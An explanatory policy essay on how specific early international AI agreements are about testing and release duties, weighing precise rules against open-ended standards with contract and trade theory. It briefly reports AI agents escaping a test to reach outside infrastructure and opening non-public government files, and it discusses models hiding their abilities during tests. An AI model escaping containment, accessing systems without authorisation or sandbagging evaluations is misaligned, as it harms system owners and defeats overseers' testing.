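# Fixing evaluation and deployment duties in early international AI agreements

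## What early AI agreements are and how specific they have been

International agreements on artificial intelligence are undertakings between governments, sometimes with companies as co-signatories, about how developers build, test and release AI systems. Many of those since 2024 deal with frontier models: general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments fear that a model of this kind could help an attacker make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or that it could act outside its operators' control. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files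 on a government health-statistics portal, as Biometric Update recounts in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

Governments find it hard to draft rules for AI models because nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do, or which tests will still reveal it. They can set test methods, numerical limits and release conditions now, before the systems they cover exist, or they can agree on general aims and leave the details to later rules and a procedure for settling disputes. So far they have nearly always chosen general aims. Where a text does contain a firm condition, the companies themselves define its content.

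### The choice in one case

Testing before release is a natural place to start because many governments already favour it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, ranks it as the strongest point of agreement among the major powers. Suppose two governments agree that developers must test dangerous models before release. Ministers could sign that quickly, but their lawyers would then have to decide whether to specify the tests and the failing result now or leave them for later.

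An early agreement that fixed evaluation and deployment duties might require any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic steps to answer an agreed set of questions on laboratory virology. A government institute would run the test with the model's refusals of dangerous requests switched off. The developer could not release the model if it scored higher than the average practising virologist.

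This invented clause contains most of the parts that any such agreement needs. It imposes a *duty*, something a party must do or refrain from doing, rather than just an aim the parties share. The duty's *trigger* is the condition that brings it into force for a particular model or developer. Here the trigger is a *compute threshold*, a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. The governments could instead have used a *capability threshold*, which depends on what a model can do, such as give real help in making a biological weapon.

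The virology questions are part of an *evaluation standard*, an agreed method of testing that specifies who the evaluators are, what they test, what access they get and how they interpret the results. The virologists' average score is a *deployment threshold*, the level of capability or risk above which a developer may release the model only with stated safeguards, or not at all.

The other way to write the clause is shorter: each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure adequate testing of dangerous models. That is an *open-ended standard*, a provision whose content someone settles case by case, after the conduct has happened. The virology clause is a *precise rule*, since a developer can work out what it demands before training begins. (The two uses of "standard" are unrelated. An evaluation standard can be as exact as a recipe.)

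Suppose that a year later a developer reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power. The precise clause no longer covers the model, so the governments need a *revision procedure*, an agreed way to change the technical terms without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. The vague clause still covers the model, but the governments disagree about whether a weekend of testing was adequate. They need a *dispute procedure*, an agreed way to settle disagreements over what a provision means or whether someone broke it, which can range from consultation to a binding ruling.

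The two governments also don't have to treat every part of an agreement the same way. They might fix who does the testing but leave the test questions open, or fix what triggers a test but argue for years about what score counts as failing.

### Three measures of an agreement

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) describes differences like these by grading international agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules.

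Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree. Obligation ranges from an unconditional legal duty to an explicit statement that no party intends to be bound. Precision ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through rules that leave broad discretion, to provisions so vague that no one could tell whether a party had complied. Delegation ranges from courts with binding jurisdiction to political bargaining alone.

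Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. Abbott and colleagues cited the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as having high obligation and high precision but little delegation. The two sides counted missiles exactly and let no court rule on the count. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but required few specific actions. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Cold War states set out principles for European security, was detailed but not legally binding.

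Our two governments could therefore put the virology clause into a non-binding communiqué, or put "appropriate measures" into a treaty. The treaty is not necessarily the stronger text. Its strength depends largely on whether the parties delegate its interpretation to a court or committee. A body that applies a vague duty year after year gives it content, because developers can learn from each ruling what the duty requires. Without such a body, each party judges its own conduct and can count whatever it did as "appropriate".

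### Promises by companies

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the clearest release condition in any of these texts, and one of the oldest. Sixteen AI companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to assess its models before deployment and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. If it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

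The commitments call for a threshold, an assessment and a consequence, but leave companies to define all three. They list no intolerable capabilities and set no method for identifying them. Companies were to take input from their home governments "as appropriate" and publish their own policies by the next summit. The resulting developer safety frameworks set out the safeguards a company will apply at each capability threshold.

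The obligation is voluntary, no third party has authority to declare a breach, and precision is uneven. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, but the text alone doesn't show whether the framework's thresholds are any good. A company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to withhold a model.

The closing statement of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, did not fill those blanks and was no more exact than the agreement before it. Canada's Prime Minister's Office published it as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has six main priorities, including making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but none of them contains a duty to test anything.

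A more recent company pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is American rather than international. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Press accounts do not mention any dangerous capability that would oblige a signatory to hold back a model.

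### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. Signing does not by itself oblige a state to carry out the treaty's duties. The convention comes into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

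The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the most legally binding of the texts covered here, since states that ratify it take on duties under international law. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include testing AI systems before first use, but only "where appropriate". Parties must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though they do not have to impose one.

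A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. It may also choose, by declaration, whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of these exceptions, a government could comply fully and still have no test for a frontier model that a private developer plans to release next month.

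Parties in dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through a conference of all the parties. This is near the low end of the scale for delegation, because no one can impose a settlement. Amendments need the acceptance of every party, which is a slow way to change anything like a test score.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

Incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere had shifted opinion by September 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. She listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France,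 Japan and India as absent.

The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

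"Mandatory" is a strange word in that list because governments, which could require testing, are instead asking companies to do it. None of the signatories undertakes to pass a law. "Qualified" and "sufficient" are open-ended standards that nobody yet has the job of interpreting, and the leaders don't specify the capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) likewise reports that the call is not binding, sets up no agency or testing regime, and leaves such details to negotiation.

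Requiring tests "before release" creates a further problem, because it fixes release as the point at which the danger is assumed to start. The leaders cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. According to Biometric Update, the summer's OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all happened during testing, before the models reached any customer. A duty to test before release would not have prevented them, and more testing in poorly isolated environments could cause more of them.

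Trump quickly rejected the call. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the United States would not accept (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

France produced a fuller text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, seven weeks later. It came out of a meeting on 9 November, when President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video link. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the most detailed account of its clauses, taken from the French presidency's communiqué. Signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. Evaluators are to look in particular at cyberattacks,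 nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have mechanisms for interrupting them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

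This goes further than the September call in listing what to test. Two laboratories could use it to study the same dangers, but they would still lack a common method and a definition of a failing result. The published accounts contain no promise to withhold a model that does badly, and they differ on the off-switch. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the firms had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, while ABC Color reported that they would set up the means of doing so. A developer could meet the second commitment without ever using the switch.

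The communiqué is not binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that it gives no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told the Canadian broadcaster Global News that he had nothing against the communiqué's contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on the Paris Call's three priorities, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but the list of initial signatories is shorter than the guest list. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which draws on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten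 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. ABC Color reported that the British and Japanese leaders and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on that list. Global News counted Japan among the first endorsers, though it may have confused attendees with signatories. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House Accord in September, had not signed the Paris Call when BetaKit reported on it.

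Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, that companies should have to accept the principles to enter markets. Companies that refused would then lose market access. Vagueness would also matter more, since customs officers or regulators would need some way to tell whether a company had kept its word.

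### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, have signed neither declaration, but they have a more limited arrangement of their own. The White House described it in a fact sheet on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet provides for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

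The two governments have a subject to discuss and a channel for discussing it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

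The candidates for that threshold could lead to different decisions about the same incident. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system disabling a hospital in an unintended cyberattack. If the portal in the Australian case had been Chinese and the agent American, the agent would have opened non-public files but, according to the later review, seen no sensitive personal data. The United States would notify China under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's. Each government could sincerely believe that it was keeping the agreement while the other felt deceived, and the fact sheet would not resolve the dispute.

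Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what is publicly known about that meeting comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who gave his account on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reproduces his account. Bessent cited no written text and described the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

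These rules differ in scope. The widest would apply to an automated air-defence battery choosing a target, while the narrowest might not, provided that a general had ordered the campaign. "Involved" could mean approving each strike or watching a screen. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding may still have value as a shared taboo, but it does not apply to the testing or release of civilian models.

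### The agreements side by side

The table compares each agreement with the five parts of the two governments' clause. The entries for the White House Accord and the Paris Call are based on press accounts, and those for the US-China arrangement are based on Berkowitz's description of the September fact sheet.

| Agreement | Trigger | Test | Release condition | Revision procedure | Dispute procedure |
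|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company's own risk thresholds | Assessment before deployment; no method | Yes: no release if risk stays above the company's threshold | None in common; companies review their own policies | None |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Potential to interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | "Where appropriate"; no method | None; duty to assess the need for a ban | Amendment, with every party's acceptance | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
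| Call for Control, September 2026 | "Capability thresholds", unnamed | Testing before deployment, independent evaluation; no method | None | None | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | "SI incidents", undefined | None | None | None; further talks | None; a channel for communication |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None in press accounts | External auditor; no test in press accounts | None in press accounts | None in press accounts | None in press accounts |
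| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Most advanced" models, with no line in press accounts | Dangers to examine; method left to a common framework | None in press accounts; means of interrupting a model | None in press accounts | None in press accounts |

None of the agreements in the table includes a number. The treaty is the only binding text, and its wording is vague. Only one text sets a real condition for release, but it is voluntary and lets each company write its own threshold. Apart from the treaty's provision for negotiation, there is no agreed way to settle disputes.

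Governments do set specific numbers in domestic rules. GCSP's article describes a US executive order of June 2026 for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and a New York law that sets a window of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. Reluctance to be bound by other countries is therefore probably part of the reason international agreements lack such numbers, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. A deadline in hours is also much easier to write than a failing score on a test of biological knowledge, and it stays useful for longer.

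### What is under negotiation

The United States does sign AI agreements to protect the technology. On 16 November it joined the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, a commitment to safeguard sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reported. Keeping models and chips from people who might misuse them is different from testing what the models do.

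Proposals at the United Nations are larger but, so far, no more specific. All its members met on AI governance for the first time in July 2026, at the Geneva meeting recorded in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Reports differ on what Secretary-General António Guterres asked of states at the end of a summit in Barbados in November. dpa-AFX reported that he asked them to "begin discussions" on a risk management framework, while Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that he asked them to develop one within the next year, "principles-based" and with independent oversight. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement during his country's G20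 presidency in 2027.

The Red Lines campaign urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable and operational limits with robust enforcement. None of the texts in the table sets limits of this kind.

Singapore has made the most developed proposal. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. Biometric Update reports that he cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting the proposal.

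Balakrishnan would begin with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and with cross-border incident reporting, because countries do not trust one another enough for more. Even with this limited cooperation, if one government tests a model and finds it safe, another has to decide whether to accept the result or run its own test. A convention without an agreed testing method would leave that decision open.

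## The cost of writing a rule early and of deciding later

If negotiators don't settle in a convention whether one government must accept another's test result, they avoid an argument that others will have later, when a particular model is waiting for release. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of postponement for decades, mostly in domestic law, private contracts and trade agreements. They treat the choice between a precise rule and an open-ended standard as a trade-off between earlier and later costs.

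Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, describes the academic view that parties weigh the "front-end" cost of drafting a contract against the "back-end" cost of enforcing it, but adds that practising lawyers have hardly heard of this view. The people who draft contracts may therefore not think this way, which makes the theory more useful as advice on how to write an agreement than as an explanation of why existing agreements look the way they do.

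### Paying before or after

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by whether their content is set before or after people act. Either way, somebody has to work out what conduct is acceptable. To write the virology clause, the two governments would have to hire experts and agree on a failing score before signing. With a duty of "adequate" testing, they could skip that work, but each developer would have to guess what an adjudicator would accept, and the adjudicator would have to do the experts' work during a dispute.

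A precise rule usually takes more work to write than a vague one and less work to apply. The parties do the extra work once and save a little each time someone applies the rule, so precision is worth the effort when the conduct is frequent and the cases are similar. A speed limit is worth setting because thousands of drivers use the same road every day. If a type of case comes up once in ten years, it takes less work to let a court decide it then.

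The timing of a rule also affects whether developers follow it. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer that knows the failing score can plan its safeguards around it during training, while one that would have to pay lawyers to predict the score may not seek advice.

Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as separate from the choice between a precise rule and an open-ended standard. The common complaint that precise rules are crude, because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, is about detail. A precise rule can be elaborate, with a different score for each kind of model, and an adjudicator can apply an open-ended standard by picking a single rough cut-off. So a negotiator who finds 10²⁶ operations too blunt a trigger doesn't yet have a reason to prefer "appropriate measures". She may just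 want a more detailed trigger, which would take more work to draft.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose an agreement covers ten model releases a year for three years. A precise rule costs 20 to negotiate and 1 per release to apply. Once the rule is out of date, it costs 10 more per release, because officials hold up harmless models, overlook dangerous ones and argue about exemptions. An open-ended standard costs 5 to negotiate and 4 per release to apply, because developers and adjudicators have to work out what it requires each time.

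| Text | Calculation | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended standard | 5 + (30 × 4) | 125 |
| Precise rule, valid for all three years | 20 + (30 × 1) | 50 |
| Precise rule, valid for the first year only | 20 + (30 × 1) + (20 × 10) | 250 |
| Precise rule, kept valid by two revisions at 10 each | 20 + (30 × 1) + (2 × 10) | 70 |

The precise rule is either the cheapest or the most expensive choice, depending on how long it stays valid. If it never goes out of date, it saves 75 compared with the open-ended standard. Each year out of date costs 100, so without revision the saving is gone after nine months, and the rule must stay valid for 2.25 of the three years to break even.

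The usual argument for a precise rule is that it will be applied often, but this argument works only if the rule's content stays right. With a hundred releases a year instead of ten, the drafting cost becomes trivial, but the rule still has to stay valid for about 2.1 years, because the penalty for being out of date also applies to every release.

Revision makes much more difference. Each revision costs 10, the same as the penalty on one release under an outdated rule, so preventing one such release offsets it. The parties could revise the rule seven times and the total cost would still be slightly lower than that of the open-ended standard. But the 70 in the table assumes that both revisions arrive on time. If each came six months late, ten releases would fall under an outdated text and the cost would rise to 170. Each revision can be about three months late before the open-ended standard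 has the lower cost. An amendment that needs every party's acceptance, as in the Council of Europe's convention, is unlikely to arrive within that margin.

### Why parties leave gaps

In economics, a complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that covers every action in every possible situation. Hardly any real contract comes close. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but it omits exceptions the parties presumably intend, for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

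Their paper is about giving AI systems goals that match what people want, but its list of reasons for incomplete contracts also applies to treaties. Some gaps arise because the parties fail to imagine a situation or decide that imagining it isn't worth the effort. Complicated terms take more evidence to enforce and give courts more chances to make mistakes. Some conditions matter a great deal, but no court can verify them at reasonable cost or nobody can describe them unambiguously. An AI agreement might sensibly forbid the release of a model that hides its abilities during tests, but the drafters would struggle to define hiding, and an outside tribunal would struggle to prove it.

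Other gaps make sense even if drafting would take no time or money. Parties who expect to know more later may leave a term open, planning to renegotiate it or to have a better-informed adjudicator fill it in. This is a good argument for leaving most details out of an early AI agreement. But such a plan needs a date for the renegotiation or an adjudicator with the power to decide, and the Call for Control has neither.

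Parties also leave gaps for strategic reasons. One party may keep quiet about a danger because proposing a clause on it would reveal what it knows. For example, a government whose leading developer had privately found a new way to misuse its models might not want to raise the subject with a rival. Parties may also leave a term vague, even though they could specify it, because they fear that being exact would encourage bad behaviour that the contract can't cover. If a treaty fixed the virology questions in an evaluation, a developer could train its model to do badly on those questions and leave the underlying knowledge in place. An outsider can't easily tell a planned gap from a self-serving one by reading the text alone.

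Gaps matter less if the parties can trust whoever interprets the text. Shavell (2006) described interpretation as a function that converts the written contract into the one that actually governs the parties. He showed that parties do better under interpretation than under enforcement of the contract as written, because interpretation can improve flawed terms and the prospect of it lets the parties write simpler ones. On this view, two governments that sign a duty of "adequate testing" haven't finished choosing their agreement until they choose its interpreter, since a panel of virologists and a panel of trade lawyers could interpret the same sentence as very different duties.

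### What the trade models assume

Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2010) applied this reasoning to treaties in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*. They assume that governments want to restrain one another's import tariffs and domestic subsidies, because a country with enough market power can use either to shift world prices in its favour at its trading partners' expense. They also assume that an agreement costs more to negotiate and draft the more policies it restrains and the more contingencies it describes. The governments then decide which policies are worth including in the agreement.

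According to Maggi's summary of the results in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (2011), it is never best to restrain subsidies but not tariffs. It can be best to restrain only tariffs if the countries trade little, have little power over prices, or would find subsidies a poor substitute for tariffs. As trade grows, the freedom to subsidise does more damage, and restraining subsidies becomes worthwhile. Maggi suggests that this may be why the World Trade Organization (WTO) regulates domestic subsidies in a way that the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did not.

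AI agreements have no tariffs, so this carries over only by analogy. Public release may be the closest counterpart to the tariff, and a developer's internal use of a model the closest counterpart to the subsidy. If internal use gives a developer most of the benefits of a model and exposes everyone else to most of its dangers, an agreement that restricts only release leaves a close substitute unrestricted. The incidents of summer 2026, which happened during testing, suggest that much of the danger arises before release. The growth of trade also has a counterpart, since a gap in an agreement that does little harm while models are weak could do much more once their failures cross borders.

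The model of Horn and colleagues also explains why governments promise a maximum tariff, which they may go below, rather than an exact one. A deployment threshold is likewise a maximum, because a developer may still hold back an AI model that scores below it. Horn and colleagues' model can also justify an escape clause that lets a government raise its tariff when imports surge. During a surge, the government has the most to gain by evading the agreement through subsidies, so some tariff relief reduces the temptation.

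### How good the tribunal is

Governments that leave terms open need to decide what a tribunal may do about them. In *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, Maggi and Staiger (2011) observed that most WTO disputes seem to concern vague provisions or matters the agreement doesn't cover. In their model, an importing government may protect its market when it shouldn't, and an exporting government may file an unwarranted complaint. Disputes are costly, and the tribunal can't be sure which policy would be best for the two countries together.

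The tribunal could interpret vague terms, fill gaps in the text, or override clear terms that have turned out badly. Which of these powers the governments should grant, and how they should write the agreement, depends on the tribunal's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the tribunal's information | How to write the agreement | What the tribunal should do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Leave the governments discretion | Fill the gaps |
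| Intermediate | Use vague terms | Interpret them in disputes |
| Low | Use either vague or rigid terms | Neither interpret nor fill gaps |

Letting the tribunal override a clear obligation is never the best option, however accurate the tribunal is. This is presumably because parties with a tribunal accurate enough to do this well would have done better to leave the matter open from the start.

The number of cases a tribunal hears is a poor guide to how well it works. If a tribunal is accurate and both governments can predict its ruling, neither has much reason to provoke one, and in the model the threat of a ruling can be enough to produce the best outcome. Disputes become more common as accuracy falls, because each side is tempted to gamble that the tribunal will make a mistake.

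Suppose the two governments disagree about whether a weekend of testing was adequate. To decide accurately, the panel would need access to the model, the test records, and experts who could tell whether the model had performed below its real ability. If it had that access, the governments could keep the agreement short and give the panel wide powers. That would be a bad arrangement if the panel had only each side's press releases. So even governments that want to postpone most decisions have reason to agree early on the panel's access.

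Maggi's explanation of why the threat of a ruling works applies imperfectly to AI, because it assumes that governments can tell which policy is best and need only an incentive to choose it. The developer of a new frontier model and its government may not know whether releasing it is safe. The prospect of an accurate ruling might push them to investigate, but it can't give them knowledge that nobody has.

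Other contract theorists worry less about weak courts. *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* (Gennaioli and Ponzetto, 2015) models opportunistic litigants and biased judges, and finds that the best contract is vague even when courts are very imperfect. The model concerns a principal hiring an agent, a relationship quite unlike that of two rival states, so it bears less directly on treaties. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a weak tribunal calls for a rigid text.

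It is also unclear whether rulings should bind later cases. Maggi reports that a binding precedent reduces future disputes by removing uncertainty, but makes a dispute today more likely. Precedent is more likely to help when rulings are inaccurate and when governments care little about the future or are unlikely to deal with each other repeatedly. This counts against relying on the first few rulings on AI models to build up a body of law between the United States and China. The two governments will deal with each other for a long time, so each would have a strong reason to fight over the first ruling.

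All of this is theory, with some support from data. In *Trade Disputes and Settlement*, Maggi and Staiger (2018) extended the analysis to governments that can settle before or after a ruling, and found that the outcomes of trade disputes supported one of its key predictions. Nobody has comparable data for AI agreements, since none of them has a tribunal.

### Few releases, and not much alike

A handful of companies release most frontier models. Even if together they released several dozen a year, a precise rule for those models would apply far less often than most precise rules do. The models also differ from one another, and a new one may be able to do things that no earlier model could. On Kaplow's reasoning, both the small number of releases and the differences between models favour deciding later.

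It's hard to say how strongly frequent releases favour a precise rule. In the invented example, a precise rule that never goes out of date becomes less costly than the open-ended standard after only five releases, but with one release a year it would cost more, at 23 against 17. The result also depends on the cost of negotiation. At ten releases a year, the rule could cost up to 95 to negotiate, instead of 20, before it lost its advantage. No one has yet negotiated a treaty on testing, so we don't know whether a real one would cost too much to negotiate for the rule to keep that advantage.

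An open-ended standard also improves more slowly when only a few models are released each year, because they may produce one dispute or none. If the next disputed model is very different, the earlier ruling may not help much.

### How long a precise rule would last

The invented rule had to stay valid for 2.25 years. One way to judge whether that is realistic is by how fast AI models improve. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

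Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), though that figure is for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

The differences between these estimates compound. Over 2.25 years, task length would grow about 18 times with a doubling time of 196 days, 110 times with four months, and 600 times with 89 days. The governments might set a trigger at eight times the best current result so that it would apply only to exceptional models. With a doubling time of four months, the best models would reach it in a year, and soon afterwards it would apply to nearly every new frontier model. To keep the best models below the trigger for 2.25 years,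 the governments would have to set it at about 110 times the best current result, and it would apply to no models during that time.

METR's figures have known problems. In March 2026 it corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. That matters little here, since at a four-month doubling time 20 per cent is less than six weeks of progress. A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours". The series therefore can't show whether the same pace continued beyond that point. (The benchmark itself had gone out of date, as agreed tests tend to.)

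Task length also doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model could get much better at them without learning any more virology. Faster progress mainly makes provisions outdated sooner if they depend on how capable models are, such as a failing score or a list of test questions. It hardly affects a reporting deadline.

### When harm comes before the ruling

Waiting for a ruling under an open-ended standard is tolerable when a party can undo the conduct or pay for the damage. It's much less tolerable if a developer publishes a model that anyone can copy and someone uses it to make a pathogen. A tribunal could rule a year later that the developer's testing was inadequate, but the copies would still exist.

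The cost example left out this kind of harm. In that example, a precise rule that stayed valid for only one year cost 250, or 125 more than the open-ended standard. If the rule lowered the chance of an accident costing 12,500 by one percentage point, the expected saving would cover the difference. Someone who thinks such an accident is plausible can therefore prefer early precision even for a rule that won't last. This argument holds only if the rule does lower the chance of an accident. An outdated test might not, and it could make matters worse if developers treated a pass as permission to release.

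Trade theorists have studied one way to cope with uncertainty that needs neither detailed terms nor a wise tribunal. Under a liability rule, a government may depart from its commitment if it pays compensation. The alternative is a property rule, which gives one side an entitlement that the other can change only with its consent. Maggi reports that liability rules tend to be better when the joint benefits of a commitment are very uncertain, as they certainly are with AI, but that property rules tend to be better when compensation is costly to transfer. No payment would be enough for deaths in an engineered epidemic, and governments have no efficient way to compensate one another even for lost trade. They usually do it by letting the injured party raise its own tariffs.

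The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to decide before a model is released, but the decision can still come after a treaty is signed. Governments could leave the test questions and the failing score out of the treaty and still forbid release until an agreed body had examined the model. The body would then use the latest knowledge and decide before release could cause harm. The parties would need to fix the ban on earlier release at the start and accept that a slow or mistaken body could hold up a safe model.

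Governments could also wait before agreeing to anything. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, discussed the case for waiting until AI is clearer, though they were writing about cooperation among AI policy researchers rather than states. They doubted that many people held this view firmly, and replied that policy work done today might stay useful for longer than its critics assume. They also warned that the field would become more rigid as the interests of those involved hardened. The cost models omit this effect because they compare two ways of writing an agreement that the parties are willing to sign. After waiting three years, governments may know much better which of them would lose from the agreement, and those that would lose may no longer want to sign.

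## Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

Governments that know they would lose from an AI agreement are unlikely to sign it, and the main argument for fixing terms early is that few of them can know this at the start. Drawing on the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, wrote about a "veil of uncertainty", meaning conditions that make it hard for parties to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. In the philosopher John Rawls's better-known thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, whereas governments behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are but can't tell how a rule will affect them.

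Suppose two governments are deciding who should pay when an AI agent from one country disables a hospital in the other. If the agent could come from either country, neither gains much by pushing for a rule that favours one side, and both have reason to choose terms they could accept in either position. If all the developers were in one country, its government would know which side it was on and would bargain accordingly. This might help explain why states manage to set up institutions for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar, a question Young (1989) asked in *The politics of international regime formation*.

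Bans also have fewer opponents when no army has bought the weapon yet, because no general has to give it up and no factory has to close.

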